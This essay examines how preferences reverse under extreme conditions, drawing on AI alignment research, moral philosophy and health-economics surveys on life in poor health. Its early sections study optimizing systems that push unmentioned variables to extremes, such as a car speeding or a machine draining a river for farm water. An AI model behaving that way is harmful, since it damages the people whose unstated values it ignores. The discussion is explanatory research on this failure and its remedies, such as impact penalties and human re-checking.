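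Armstrong later worked on the same problem under the name "concept extrapolation", which he explained in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He calls the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal "model splintering", and concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the goal beyond that breakdown. In his example, a system is rewarded for pictures of smiling people, which all have the word "happy" written on them, while pictures of people who aren't smiling have the word "sad". The system then becomes able to write "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. The old rewards don't determine whether the face or the word matters, so Armstrong wants the system to notice that the two have separated and produce both interpretations of the goal.

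New data can show which possibilities are worth considering. In a simpler task, every picture has a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could do just as well by using only the upper left curve. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one would give the program evidence that the two digits can vary separately. Armstrong thinks getting the right extension onto the list of candidates may be harder than choosing it from the list.

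The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a harder case. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps growing, so its length keeps reaching new values. A person's behavior so far might fit equally well with always wanting a high bank balance and with wanting a high balance until the blockchain reaches some future length, then a low one afterwards. Armstrong replied that a real reversal of this kind should leave traces in the person's behavior, that other human values don't work this way, and that people would reject such a reversal if asked. He would also consider adding a rule that values don't flip for no reason.

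That rule deals with the blockchain, but in the heating example it could lead the system to recommend more heating at 35 degrees. Armstrong allows for a flip if there is evidence that one is coming. The household's falling willingness to pay is such evidence, but a list of its choices when heating is free would not show it. The system therefore needs data on how strong preferences are, or prior information that temperature affects the value of heating in a way that the blockchain doesn't affect the value of a bank balance.

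Armstrong also suggests combining the candidate extensions cautiously, so that the result is acceptable under all of them. This can work when the candidates assign value to different things, such as art and human lives, because a world can have plenty of both. It fails when one candidate is the reverse of the other, which is the case when background conditions might reverse a preference. Filan pointed out that averaging a value and its opposite gives zero, which would leave the system indifferent. Armstrong accepted that cautious combination doesn't really work for directly opposed values.

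In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that preferences are the right target for a general assistant. They argue that because preferences change and depend on context, learning a reward function from them suits only narrow tasks and contexts, and that a general assistant should instead follow standards for its role that the people affected have agreed on. Such standards could require the assistant to stop and ask when conditions are unfamiliar, whereas a reward function learned under ordinary conditions would not. But people also write standards with ordinary conditions in mind, so a standard can have a limited range too.

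### Why optimization produces extremes

In the examples so far, the extreme condition came from outside, like a fire or a heat wave, but a machine can also cause one. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

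If a car's only objective is to reach the airport as soon as possible, it will drive as fast as it can without crashing, because the objective includes nothing to weigh against the time saved. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues explained that an objective covering only some aspects of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the others.

People who state a ceteris paribus preference assume that the variables they leave out will stay the same, or at least normal. An objective that omits those variables doesn't limit how far a machine can change them. For example, a passenger who says "I'd rather get there sooner" is comparing two ordinary journeys, but if a designer copies the remark into the car's objective, it also applies to journeys at 250 kilometres an hour.

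Russell wrote that the unstated variables will "often" be set to extreme values, and two online essays question even that. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* agrees that extremes are likely if maximizing the stated variables pushes them to values that would not occur naturally. But extremes may be much less likely if the machine only has to bring the stated variables to plausible values. A car that has two hours to spare before it must arrive at six has no need to speed. However, making an outcome as certain as possible is also a form of optimization, as the essay's title indicates. A car that has to minimize variation in its arrival time might block other traffic from the road.

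*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that a machine is likely to go to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real machine does. A car that is uncertain how it handles at 250 kilometres an hour has a reason to slow down, since a crash would delay it. This protects the passengers only because they are in the car. The uncertainty gives the car no reason to avoid waking people along the road, because the noise can't delay it.

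According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it. One of these, which they call extremal Goodhart, occurs when optimization pushes a measure so far that its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, students who study for five hours a day may get better marks than those who study for two. A program might use hours of study as its measure of learning, based on accurate data that came only from students who slept. It could then assign 20 hours a day, and the students would be too tired to learn.

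### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions, leaving any valued attribute out of an objective eventually does unlimited harm. Their model makes these assumptions:

- A person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- The attributes draw on a shared limit, so once the limit is reached, more of one requires less of another.
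- Each attribute has a lower bound, below which it can't fall.
- A robot has an objective that increases with some of the attributes and omits the rest, and it raises this objective towards the highest possible value.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective. This isn't always bad, because the lower bound may be quite comfortable.

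The main theorem gives conditions under which leaving attributes out is bad. It requires that for every utility level u, however low, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit within the set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound, the robot eventually brings utility down to u or below, regardless of which attributes the designer included or which algorithm the robot uses.

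Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, there is an incomplete objective that the robot can raise as far as possible while utility keeps returning to at least u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give simpler conditions that together guarantee compactness. These are that utility and resource use are both sums with one term for each attribute, that each extra unit of any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the resource, and that, as an attribute grows, the extra utility per unit of resource approaches zero without ever rising.

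### A river and its farms

Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water a day between farms, F, and a river, R. The residents' utility is ln F + ln R, so they want both, and each extra unit of either matters less the more of it there is. The machine's objective is F. At the start, 20 units go to the farms and 80 to the river.

| Farms | River | Residents' utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
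| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |

The first 30 units that the machine moves make the residents better off. The next 30 undo the gain, and after that they are worse off than at the start. There is no limit to the loss, because ln R falls without limit as R approaches zero. (To match the theorem's form exactly, one takes ln F and ln R as the attributes, which have no lower limit unless the river does.)

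The residents' utility function is additive, so they prefer more water for the farms at any fixed level of the river. This harm can occur without a background reversal in that preference. The machine goes wrong by relying on it because each unit it gives the farms comes out of the river. The residents' preference about moving another unit from the river to the farms does reverse, at the point where 50 units are left in the river.

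The result fails if any one of the assumptions fails. If a law guarantees the river 30 units, the river cannot fall low enough for a disaster. The machine stops at 70 units for the farms and 30 for the river, where utility is 7.65, still higher than at the start. If the farms could get their water from the sea, they would not share a limit with the river, and the machine would have no reason to drain the river.

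Compactness fails if the residents value every unit equally wherever it goes. Their utility is then F + R, and every division of the 100 units is equally good. Even if the river could fall to −1,000,000 units while the farms got 1,000,100, utility would still be 100. The theorem relies on the residents caring more and more about the river as it shrinks.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four must add up to no more than 100. If the objective contains only two of these attributes, such as revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises at first and then falls. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. If no attribute can go below zero, maximizing the sum of revenue and engagement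 quality gives about 7.07 of each and nothing of the others, for a total of 14.1. The community still loses, but the lower bound of zero limits the loss.

The theorem also does not establish how soon the harm begins. A weak machine, or one switched off early, might move only 20 units of water and leave everyone better off.

### Penalizing side effects

One remedy is to penalize the machine for changing things its objective doesn't mention. According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 adding a large penalty for impact, measured by comparing the likely states of the world with those that would have been likely if the AI had never existed. Krakovna and colleagues compared several versions of the idea in simple simulated environments in 2018.

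Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the ideal case, in which the robot keeps other things equal by holding every omitted attribute exactly where it was. If its objective matches the person's utility with those attributes fixed, any gain in the objective is an equal gain for the person. But with the river fixed at 80 and no spare water, the farms stay at 20, and the residents miss the improvement that moving 30 units would bring.

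A weaker penalty would allow some change, but the designer has to choose its size. Suppose the machine gets 1 point for each unit it moves to the farms and loses p points for each unit the river loses. If p is less than 1, it moves all the water, and if p is more than 1, it moves none. A penalty that grows with the square of the change works better. When the machine moves d units, its score is:

d − qd²

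This is highest at d = 1/(2q), so the machine moves 30 units, the ideal amount, if q is 1/60. It moves only 3 if q is 1/6, and all 80 if q is 1/600. To choose the right q, the designer has to know how much the river matters to the residents, and a designer who knew that could have included the river in the objective.

The effect of a penalty also depends on what the outcome is compared with. In a drought, a machine with a strong penalty for any departure from 80 would take water from the farms to keep the river at its old level. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the machine, since the river would have fallen anyway. Both comparisons still require measuring change across what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes". But unlike a longer list of exceptions, a penalty can give some protection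 to things that nobody thought to list.

### Asking again when conditions change

The other remedy is to let people revise the objective as the world changes, but in general this guarantees very little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its objective before anyone could step in. In the worst case, the best a person can do is switch the robot off at once.

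They get a better result by assuming that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only to increase one in the objective. The person then chooses the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", which is the extra utility from a small increase in an attribute per unit of resources used. For the water, the sensitivities are 1/F and 1/R. At the start they are 0.05 for the farms and 0.0125 for the river, so farm water goes into the objective. If the residents check after every 10 units, they stop the machine at 50 and 50, where the sensitivities are equal.

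The residents' safety depends on how much the machine can change between checks. If it moves 70 units before anyone looks, the farms have 90, the river has 10, and utility is 6.80, lower than at the start. In this example the residents are safe only if the machine moves no more than 60 units between checks. They must also be able to change the objective when they want to. Even then, they may be unable to undo the damage if the fish have already died.

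Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies can reach the best possible state. At each check, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the objective, and the robot holds all the others fixed. But this requires someone who couldn't write a complete objective to track every attribute and know which ones matter most at the moment. That is easier than specifying their values for all conditions, because they only need to know them near the present state. It is still demanding if there are thousands of attributes or if the important one is hard to see.

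In the AXRP interview, Armstrong called asking a human a practical stopgap for current systems that would not work in the end. He had also warned in 2019 that a question can influence people's preferences, or even create a preference where none existed. This is most likely when the question is about something they have never experienced. If the river has always carried at least 60 units, residents who decide in advance about a flow of 40 have to imagine it. They could judge what they see if they waited until the flow fell that low, but by then it might be too late.

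## Thought experiments about value in unusual circumstances

In a thought experiment about value, a moral philosopher describes a situation, often one that nobody will ever face, changes one feature, and asks whether the result is better or worse. To draw a general conclusion from the case, the philosopher has to assume something about how that feature combines with others in different situations.

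### Moore's organic unities

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. This is his principle of organic unities. For example, a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness by itself can't be worth much, since people are aware of dull things all day. But awareness of a beautiful object is very valuable. Moore may not have been the first to see this, since *Moore in the Middle* (2003) quotes Thomas Baldwin's claim that Bradley had already stated the principle.

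The principle also appears in recent theories of what makes a life go well. *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka, 2019) discusses theories in which a person's good is a whole that combines something subjective, such as pleasure, with something objective, such as knowledge. Someone who accepts such a theory might usually prefer that people know more rather than less, but have no such preference about a person too depressed to enjoy anything.

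In the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, "The Ideal", Moore tests whether something is good in itself by imagining that it exists completely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. Things that are only useful for getting something else fail this test. Money, for example, would be worthless in a world that contained nothing else.

Moore's isolation test removes every background condition, which is itself an extreme setting. By his principle, a thing's value in isolation doesn't show what it will add to a whole, and in some of his examples the same thing improves one whole and worsens another. The emotion that suits a beautiful picture makes the experience of seeing it more valuable. If someone feels the same emotion towards something ugly, their whole state of mind is often very bad, although the emotion alone has little or no value. Pleasure usually improves a good state of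 mind, but a villain's hatred is worse if he enjoys it.

Moore makes the opposite claim about pain. He thinks that punishing someone whose state of mind is wicked can make things better, provided that the pain is "not too intense". He calls the value that arises only from the combination the value "as a whole", and the total the value "on the whole". Suppose the wickedness is worth −10, the pain is worth −p, and their combination adds 6 however severe the pain is. The total is then −4 − p, which is better than leaving the wickedness unpunished at −10 only if p is less than 6. With p = 2 the total is −6, and with p = 9 it is −13. The total is always negative, and Moore saw no reason to think that such a whole could ever be good.

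Many people reject retribution and think the combination adds no value, so any pain makes things worse. But even those who agree with Moore would usually say only that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, without adding his limit on how intense the suffering can be.

### The additive fallacy

In 1975 James Rachels used two imagined cases to compare killing with letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Most people struggle to see any moral difference between the two men. Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that other factors must explain why typical killings seem worse.

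Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to generalizing from the Smith and Jones pair to every other pair of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out his reasoning. The generalization assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of each factor's separate effect. If so, killing contributes the same amount wherever it occurs, and a contribution of zero in the bathroom means zero everywhere. Without this assumption, the judgment about Smith and Jones may be correct and still imply nothing about other cases.

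One of Kagan's objections is that another pair of cases might be matched just as closely and suggest the opposite. Suppose a runaway lorry is rolling towards a stranger. A driver could stop it by parking her new car in its path, but she doesn't want to lose the car, and the stranger dies. In the second case, her own car is heading for the stranger. She could swerve into a wall, but she doesn't want to lose the car, and she runs him over. In both cases the stranger dies because the driver won't sacrifice her car, but most people would probably judge the second much worse. By Rachels's reasoning, this pair would show that killing is worse in itself than letting die, which contradicts what he concludes from the bath pair.

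Kagan also asks why the factors should combine by addition at all, instead of by multiplication or some other function. Let k be 1 if the agent kills and 0 if they let someone die, and let m be 1 if they want the victim dead and 0 if they don't. One possible formula, with invented numbers, is:

wrongness = 2 + 8m + 6(1 − m)k

| Motive | Letting die | Killing |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the victim dead | 10 | 10 |
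| Wants to save a car | 2 | 8 |

The difference between killing and letting die is 6(1 − m), which is zero for Smith and Jones and six for the driver. Rachels is right about the bath case, but his general conclusion is false. He makes the same mistake as a researcher who tests the household's interest in heating only on a day when it is 20 degrees outside, finds that an extra unit is worth nothing, and concludes that heating never matters. Preferential independence requires only that the difference between the two options have the same direction against every background, but Rachels's inference also requires it to have the same size.

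Other philosophers deny that the bath pair shows killing to be no worse than letting die. Scott Hill argues that the cases don't match, because Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, while Smith had no chance to merely let his cousin die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him instead of letting him die. He judges this man worse than both Smith and Jones, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Frances Kamm thinks that if killing each man would bring his cousin back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

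Warren Quinn accepts that the two men may be equally bad, but thinks their cases are the wrong test. On his view, killing is harder to justify than letting die, and neither man has any justification. He compares this with the right to keep people out of one's home, which the police can override more easily than other citizens can. When the police break in without justification, it is at least as bad as when other citizens do. The difference between killing and letting die would then appear only when there was a substantial reason for the act, and Rachels removed any such reason from both cases.

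### Can values still add up?

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, considers a reversal based on Kant: it is better that a virtuous person is happy, but better that a vicious person is unhappy. Someone who believes that values add up might object that the difference in value between happiness and unhappiness must be the same in both cases. Brown replies that the objector counts part of the value twice. He treats the parts as propositions, and one proposition is part of another if the second implies it. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both imply "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts that shared part twice.

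If each part counts only once, an additive function can fit the Kantian ranking. Suppose the four complete cases have these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 3 |
| Vicious | −8 | −2 |

The smallest parts that don't overlap are the denials of the four cases. Let "not both vicious and happy" be worth 9, "not both vicious and unhappy" 3, "not both virtuous and unhappy" −2, and "not both virtuous and happy" −9. Each case implies the denial of the other three, so a virtuous and happy person gets 9 + 3 − 2 = 10, and a vicious and happy person gets 3 − 2 − 9 = −8. The totals for the other two cases are also correct.

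This makes values additive, but it doesn't help Rachels. Happiness contributes no fixed amount to these sums, and neither would killing if someone treated it the same way. Brown suggests "Naive Additive Fallacy" as a better name for the mistake. He thinks additivity matters only when the parts can exist by themselves, as a bicycle pedal can. Happiness doesn't meet this condition, because a happy person is also either virtuous or not.

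### When a reason changes direction

Moore thought that a thing's intrinsic value, the value it has in itself and apart from its effects, is the same in every whole. In *Are there organic unities?*, Jonathan Dancy (2003) argues that even intrinsic value can vary with context, and appeals to the link between values and reasons. He holds a view called holism about reasons, on which a consideration that favours an act in one context can count against it in another. In one of his examples, the fact that a candidate wants a job very badly can be a reason to give it to her in some circumstances and a reason not to in others. In another, the fact that an object looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the object is blue.

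A consideration can also lose its force without reversing. Derek Parfit imagined adding people with worthwhile lives to a population that is better off, without affecting anyone already there. This creates inequality. Parfit called the inequality a bad feature but said it did not make the outcome worse. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy asks how both claims can be true. If they are, a rule that subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of inequality gives the wrong answer whenever inequality arises in this way.

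Moore and Dancy can agree about how good a situation is but disagree about where its value lies. Suppose someone enjoys watching another person suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* explains that Moore could say the pleasure is good, as pleasure always is, but belongs to a whole that is bad enough to outweigh it. If the pleasure is worth 3 and its combination with the suffering is worth −5, together they add −2 to the situation's value. Dancy could say instead that the pleasure itself is worth −2 in this context and that the combination adds nothing further.

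*Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (Hurka 1998) shows that the two accounts can always give the same overall value, so someone who only wants to rank outcomes doesn't have to choose between them. Still, one account may express a particular view more naturally than the other. Moore's account seems to suit deserved punishment, because a judge can think a sentence fitting and still regard the prisoner's pain as bad. The other account suits someone who sees nothing good in a sadist's pleasure.

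In *Two kinds of holism about values*, Brown argues that we can't believe both that values add up and that each part always has the same value, because together they imply an absurd view. Moore gives up the first claim and Dancy the second. Brown prefers Moore's choice because it needs fewer separate values, and because he thinks it preserves a link between values and reasons that Dancy accepts. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle, using pleasure at another's misfortune as an extended example. But even without organic unities, pleasure would not make a fixed contribution if its own value changes with its object.

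Some critics of holism say that the original reason was incomplete. In their view, the full reason to believe that an object is red is that it looks red, the light is good, and the observer hasn't taken the drug. This full reason never supports believing that the object is blue. Holists answer that the absence of the drug is a condition that lets the object's appearance count as a reason, rather than part of the reason itself.

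Which description is right matters little for predicting another person's judgments, since the drug has to be mentioned somewhere, along with coloured glasses, eye disease and much else. Anyone trying to write out a full reason faces the same problem as the person who adds "and there is no magnet" to the law about threads. The critics are right that a reason could not support different conclusions in two cases that were alike in every respect, but this doesn't help with a new case, because nobody has ever stated every respect.

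A more moderate view is that some considerations have a default direction that only special conditions can reverse. Causing pain and deceiving someone both count against an act by default, although in poker a successful bluff is part of playing well. A candidate's eagerness has no default direction. This view resembles the normality reading, and it is useful in practice because it puts the burden on anyone who says that pain counts in favour of an act to name the special condition.

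However, the default might only reflect what is common. If nearly everyone took the colour-switching drug, things that looked red would usually be blue, and people would presumably treat that as the default. If so, a default is only a fact about ordinary background conditions. To show that pain is different, one would have to explain why it would still count against an act in a world where the exceptions were common.

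### When enough is at stake

Deontological theories forbid some acts even when they would have better consequences. An absolutist holds that it is wrong to kill an innocent person however many others it would save. A threshold deontologist thinks such a killing becomes permissible when enough is at stake, so killing one person might be wrong if it saves five but permissible if it saves a million.

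The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* describes a similar idea called lesser-evil justification. Harming someone as the lesser evil is justified only if the good achieved is much greater than the harm. The victim keeps the right not to be killed, which also explains why many people think victims are due compensation even when the harm was justified.

The number of lives that must be saved to justify a harm depends on how the harm comes about. In two cases by Philippa Foot, a judge can frame and kill an innocent man to prevent a riot that will kill five people, and the driver of a runaway trolley can turn it away from five people and towards one. Foot thought that the judge must not kill the man but that the driver may turn the trolley. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander, who would merely be letting the five die if he did nothing. Most people still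 think that he may turn the trolley. Kamm then puts five people on each track and judges that the bystander must not turn it. This suggests that the reason against killing also applies in Thomson's case, but that saving four more lives is enough to outweigh it.

The permission to kill in self-defense can also have a numerical limit. Many people think that a person may kill several murderous attackers if that is the only way to survive. In *Self-Defense and Culpability*, Arneson (2018) asks whether the person may kill a billion such attackers, and answers "Surely not."

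Critics such as Larry Alexander argue that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save 999 others, but permissible if one more person is in danger. It is hard to see why the thousandth life should matter so much more than the 999th. Strangely, the rule also gives 999 trapped people a reason to hope that somebody else wanders into the trap, because it would then be permissible to kill one outsider to save them all.

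One answer is that the threshold is vague. No single hair separates bald people from the rest, but some people are clearly bald. Similarly, two lives may clearly be too few and a million clearly enough, with no exact number in between where the answer changes. This explains why nobody can name the threshold, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to kill to save 800 people, because they must either do it or not.

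Another answer is that the threshold results from weighing. If the reason against killing weighs as much as saving 1,000 lives, the balance in favour of killing is n − 1,000, where n is the number saved. The thousandth life then matters exactly as much as the 999th. Killing would be only slightly wrong at 999 and only slightly better than refusing at 1,001, just as the household hardly cares about heating at 19 or 21 degrees. Critics can ask why the weight is 1,000 and not 900, but the same question applies to any trade-off. Few people could prove, for example, how much extra pay makes up for a longer commute.

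If deontologists weigh a right against the lives at stake, the prohibition can look like a large number in an ordinary calculation. They can reply that an outweighed right still has some force, as the duty to compensate suggests. The case of the 999 trapped people remains a problem, but not only for threshold deontology. Suppose a view gives an exact answer for every number, and holds that killing one person is wrong to save two but permissible to save a million. It must then say that at some point one more endangered person makes the killing permissible. To avoid this, one would have to let a million people die, or allow killing for any net gain in lives. Many people would find either alternative harder to accept than an arbitrary threshold.

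People who say "never kill an innocent person" usually know that the number of lives at stake can matter, but they assume that it is moderate. Within that range, the number works like a background variable, since their verdict is the same whether the killing would save two people or five. Arneson's example is similar, because anyone who thinks about self-defence assumes that there are far fewer than a billion attackers. The colour-switching drug is different, because most people would never have thought of it. A questioner can ask about the number of lives in advance and get a rough limit, but can't ask about a condition that nobody has thought of.

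### What intuitions about remote cases can show

A single clear intuition can refute a claim meant to hold under all background conditions. If it is wrong to kill a billion attackers to save one's own life, then the permission to kill in self-defence has a limit. But that limit could be a dozen attackers or a million. Most people probably picture a billion attackers as just a huge crowd and would picture a million the same way, so their intuitions can't distinguish nearby numbers.

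Moore thought that we can't compare the values of things unless we have them before our minds. He concluded that nobody is entitled to assert or deny that something unimaginable would be better than the things we know. His isolation test comes close to breaking this rule, because it isn't obvious that anyone can imagine a pleasure that exists alone, with no person, past or surroundings. A reader who tries may add some of these without noticing.

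Readers can bring in ordinary expectations in the same way, even when an example rules them out. In Foot's case, a reader may believe that someone will eventually discover the frame-up, after which nobody will trust the courts. If so, their verdict is about an ordinary judge who is likely to get caught, and it is evidence only about the standard range. A philosopher can reduce this risk by asking what would change the reader's mind. If the killing seems more acceptable when the secret lasts longer, the reader was not taking the secrecy for granted.

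Intuitions also differ between people and over time. Kamm sees a difference between Smith and Jones that most people don't. Thomson defended turning the trolley, but 22 years later she decided it was wrong. She had added a third option, in which the bystander turns the trolley onto himself. She argued that most people would not choose that, so they are not entitled to choose it for a stranger. Fitzpatrick replied that morality can't demand such extreme self-sacrifice, but that the reasons to save the larger number remain. The physical situation on the original two tracks had not changed, so Thomson's new verdict was not a background reversal. A single answer to such a case is therefore weak evidence of how someone would judge it in the end.

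Readers can judge some strange examples without imagining an extreme situation. The Egyptology objection concerns an ordinary decision about having a child, and the reader has to judge only whether ancient lives are relevant to it, which doesn't require picturing the whole population of ancient Egypt. The Repugnant Conclusion depends much more on imagination, because the reader has to picture both the size of the population and the quality of the lives.

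Imagining a condition also differs from being in it. Moore thought it was good to contemplate King Lear's suffering in a play, but that real suffering would make the whole situation bad. Someone imagining their own choices may lack the relevant bodily state. A well-fed reader who decides that, if starving, they would never steal bread from another starving person has been told about the hunger but doesn't feel it.

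## Surveys and experiments on illness, bodily need and unstated conditions

Survey researchers can ask many people the same question and vary a condition step by step, whereas a philosopher who imagines a billion attackers gives one verdict about one case. Experimenters can also create some conditions in animals instead of describing them. Much of this research concerns illness, because health economists need to know how people value health conditions that most respondents have never had.

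### More life in poor health

Health economists often measure what a treatment achieves in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and death as 0. A year in poor health usually falls in between, but a state that people consider worse than death has a negative value. In the simplest version, t years in health state q are worth:

u(q, t) = v(q) × t

Ten years in a state with a value of 0.6 are worth 6 QALYs, as much as six years in full health. A more general version replaces the number of years, t, with any increasing function w(t), so later years can count for less.

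Bleichrodt and Johannesson list three conditions behind the simple version. Health and length of life must be utility independent of each other, so that preferences between gambles over one don't depend on the other. People must also accept constant proportional trade-offs, so someone who would give up 2 of 10 years with a bad back to be healthy would give up 4 of 20. Finally, they must be neutral about risks to their life years, which the general version does not require.

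In both versions, whether a longer life is better than a shorter one depends only on the sign of v(q). A longer life is better in any health state worth living in and worse in any state worse than death. A change in health can therefore reverse the preference for a longer life, but within one state the preference must stay the same, however many years the person has already spent in it.

That is a strong assumption, because someone might put up with being bedridden for two years and find twenty unbearable. The maximal endurable time is the duration beyond which more life in a poor state makes things worse. Suppose a person values each successive year in bed as follows:

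| Year in the state | Value of that year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The total is highest after two years, which is this person's maximal endurable time. It is also a switch point, because the person prefers another year to no more life until they have spent two years in bed, and then prefers to stop. Three years are still better than immediate death, but four are worse.

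Sutherland, Llewellyn-Thomas, Boyd and Till introduced the idea in 1982. *Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences* (Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 1982 study, the share of people who preferred death to a highly dysfunctional state grew with the time they would have to spend in it. Asking the person in the table whether they prefer death to the state would reveal only the change between three and four years. To find the peak at two, a researcher has to ask them to compare different lengths of time in the same state.

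### How common the limit is

Researchers later asked 59 people directly whether they would rather live for 10 years or 20 with each of several kinds of migraine. Forty-eight preferred 10 years for at least one kind. That proportion is high, but each person had several chances to choose the shorter time, and the migraines were chosen to be unpleasant.

In *On the assessment of preferences for health and duration*, Stalmeier, Lamers and colleagues (2007) asked a representative sample of 123 Dutch people aged 18 to 45 whether living in each of five health states for a given time was better than death. As the time increased, 28% of respondents gave less favourable answers, mostly for the more severe states.

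Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues ran the most detailed test. They recruited 90 economics students, with an average age of 20, and described seven health states using five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. For each state, the students ranked 0, 13, 24, 38 and 57 more years of life. In separate sessions, they also chose between every pair of these durations. For each state, the table gives the percentage of students whose answers showed a maximal endurable time and the state's value in the standard Spanish scoring system.

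| Health state | Value | Choices | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately anxious or depressed, no other problems | 0.91 | 1.1% | 10.3% |
| Extremely anxious or depressed, no other problems | 0.54 | 13.5% | 31.0% |
| Unable to do usual activities, moderately anxious or depressed | 0.43 | 18.0% | 40.2% |
| Some trouble with washing and usual activities, moderate pain, extremely anxious or depressed | 0.25 | 25.8% | 47.1% |
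| Unable to wash or do usual activities, extreme pain, moderately anxious or depressed | −0.14 | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Confined to bed, unable to wash, some trouble with usual activities, extreme pain, moderately anxious or depressed | −0.44 | 34.8% | 42.5% |
| Worst level on all five dimensions | −0.65 | 19.1% | 14.9% |

The average across states is 22% for choices and 34% for rankings, but far more of the 90 students had a limit for at least one state, 43 in their choices and 64 in their rankings. Including one student whose choices were irregular in another way, 49% broke the QALY model's rule when choosing, compared with at least 71% when ranking. Only six students always chose the longer life in all seven states, and one always ranked it higher.

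The limit is most common for health states of intermediate severity. Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues explain that more life is always better in a very mild state and always worse in a terrible one, so the preference doesn't reverse in either. They also found that the most preferred duration gets shorter as the state gets worse. On this account, the duration at which the preference reverses is more than 57 years for mild anxiety and zero for the worst state.

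The low figure for the worst state may be partly due to the durations offered, because the shortest, apart from no more life at all, was 13 years. A person whose limit is two years would probably rank 0 years first, then 13, then 24, and so look like someone who wants no time in that state. For *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Australian adults in 2021, using durations as short as a few weeks. Almost half had a maximal endurable time for a very poor state. One participant said they could "hack it out" for a while. The preferred durations ranged from three months to two years, which would all fall between the first two options in the Spanish study, 0 and 13 years.

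Very long durations cause the opposite difficulty, since a 20-year-old may not be able to picture 57 years of illness. When Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues left that duration out, the limit became less common in every health state but did not disappear. Random answering is a poor explanation for the limit, because it would not raise the rate from 1% in the mildest state to 43% in a severe one.

The direction of the effect is less certain than these results suggest. In a 2006 study by Robinson and Spencer, most of the people who broke the QALY model's rule did so in the opposite direction, judging a poor state less bad the longer it lasted. That might be reasonable if people adapt, because the first months of a disability can be the hardest. But Robinson and Spencer tested only one state and used a more complicated question, while in the Spanish data all but four of the sets of answers that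 broke the rule did so by showing a limit.

Averages can hide reversals in individual preferences. *The time horizon matters* compares values for the same health states over 10 years and over a person's remaining life expectancy. In its larger sample of 101 people, the average value of a severe state was 0.39 over 10 years and 0.33 over the longer period. The averages for a mild state were 0.84 and 0.82, a difference that chance could explain. An average that falls but stays positive could mean that everyone's preference weakened slightly, or that most people's stayed the same while a few people's reversed.

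### When the question hides the limit

The averages just given for 10 years and for a whole life come from a time trade-off, in which a person states how many healthy years would be as good as a longer period of illness. This method can produce a procedural reversal, a change in the ranking caused only by how the question is asked. Suppose a person would rather have severe migraine for 10 years than for 20. When asked for the healthy equivalent of each, they answer "about half", which equates 10 years of migraine with 5 healthy years and 20 years with 10 healthy years. Ten healthy years are better than five, so these answers rank 20 years of migraine above 10.

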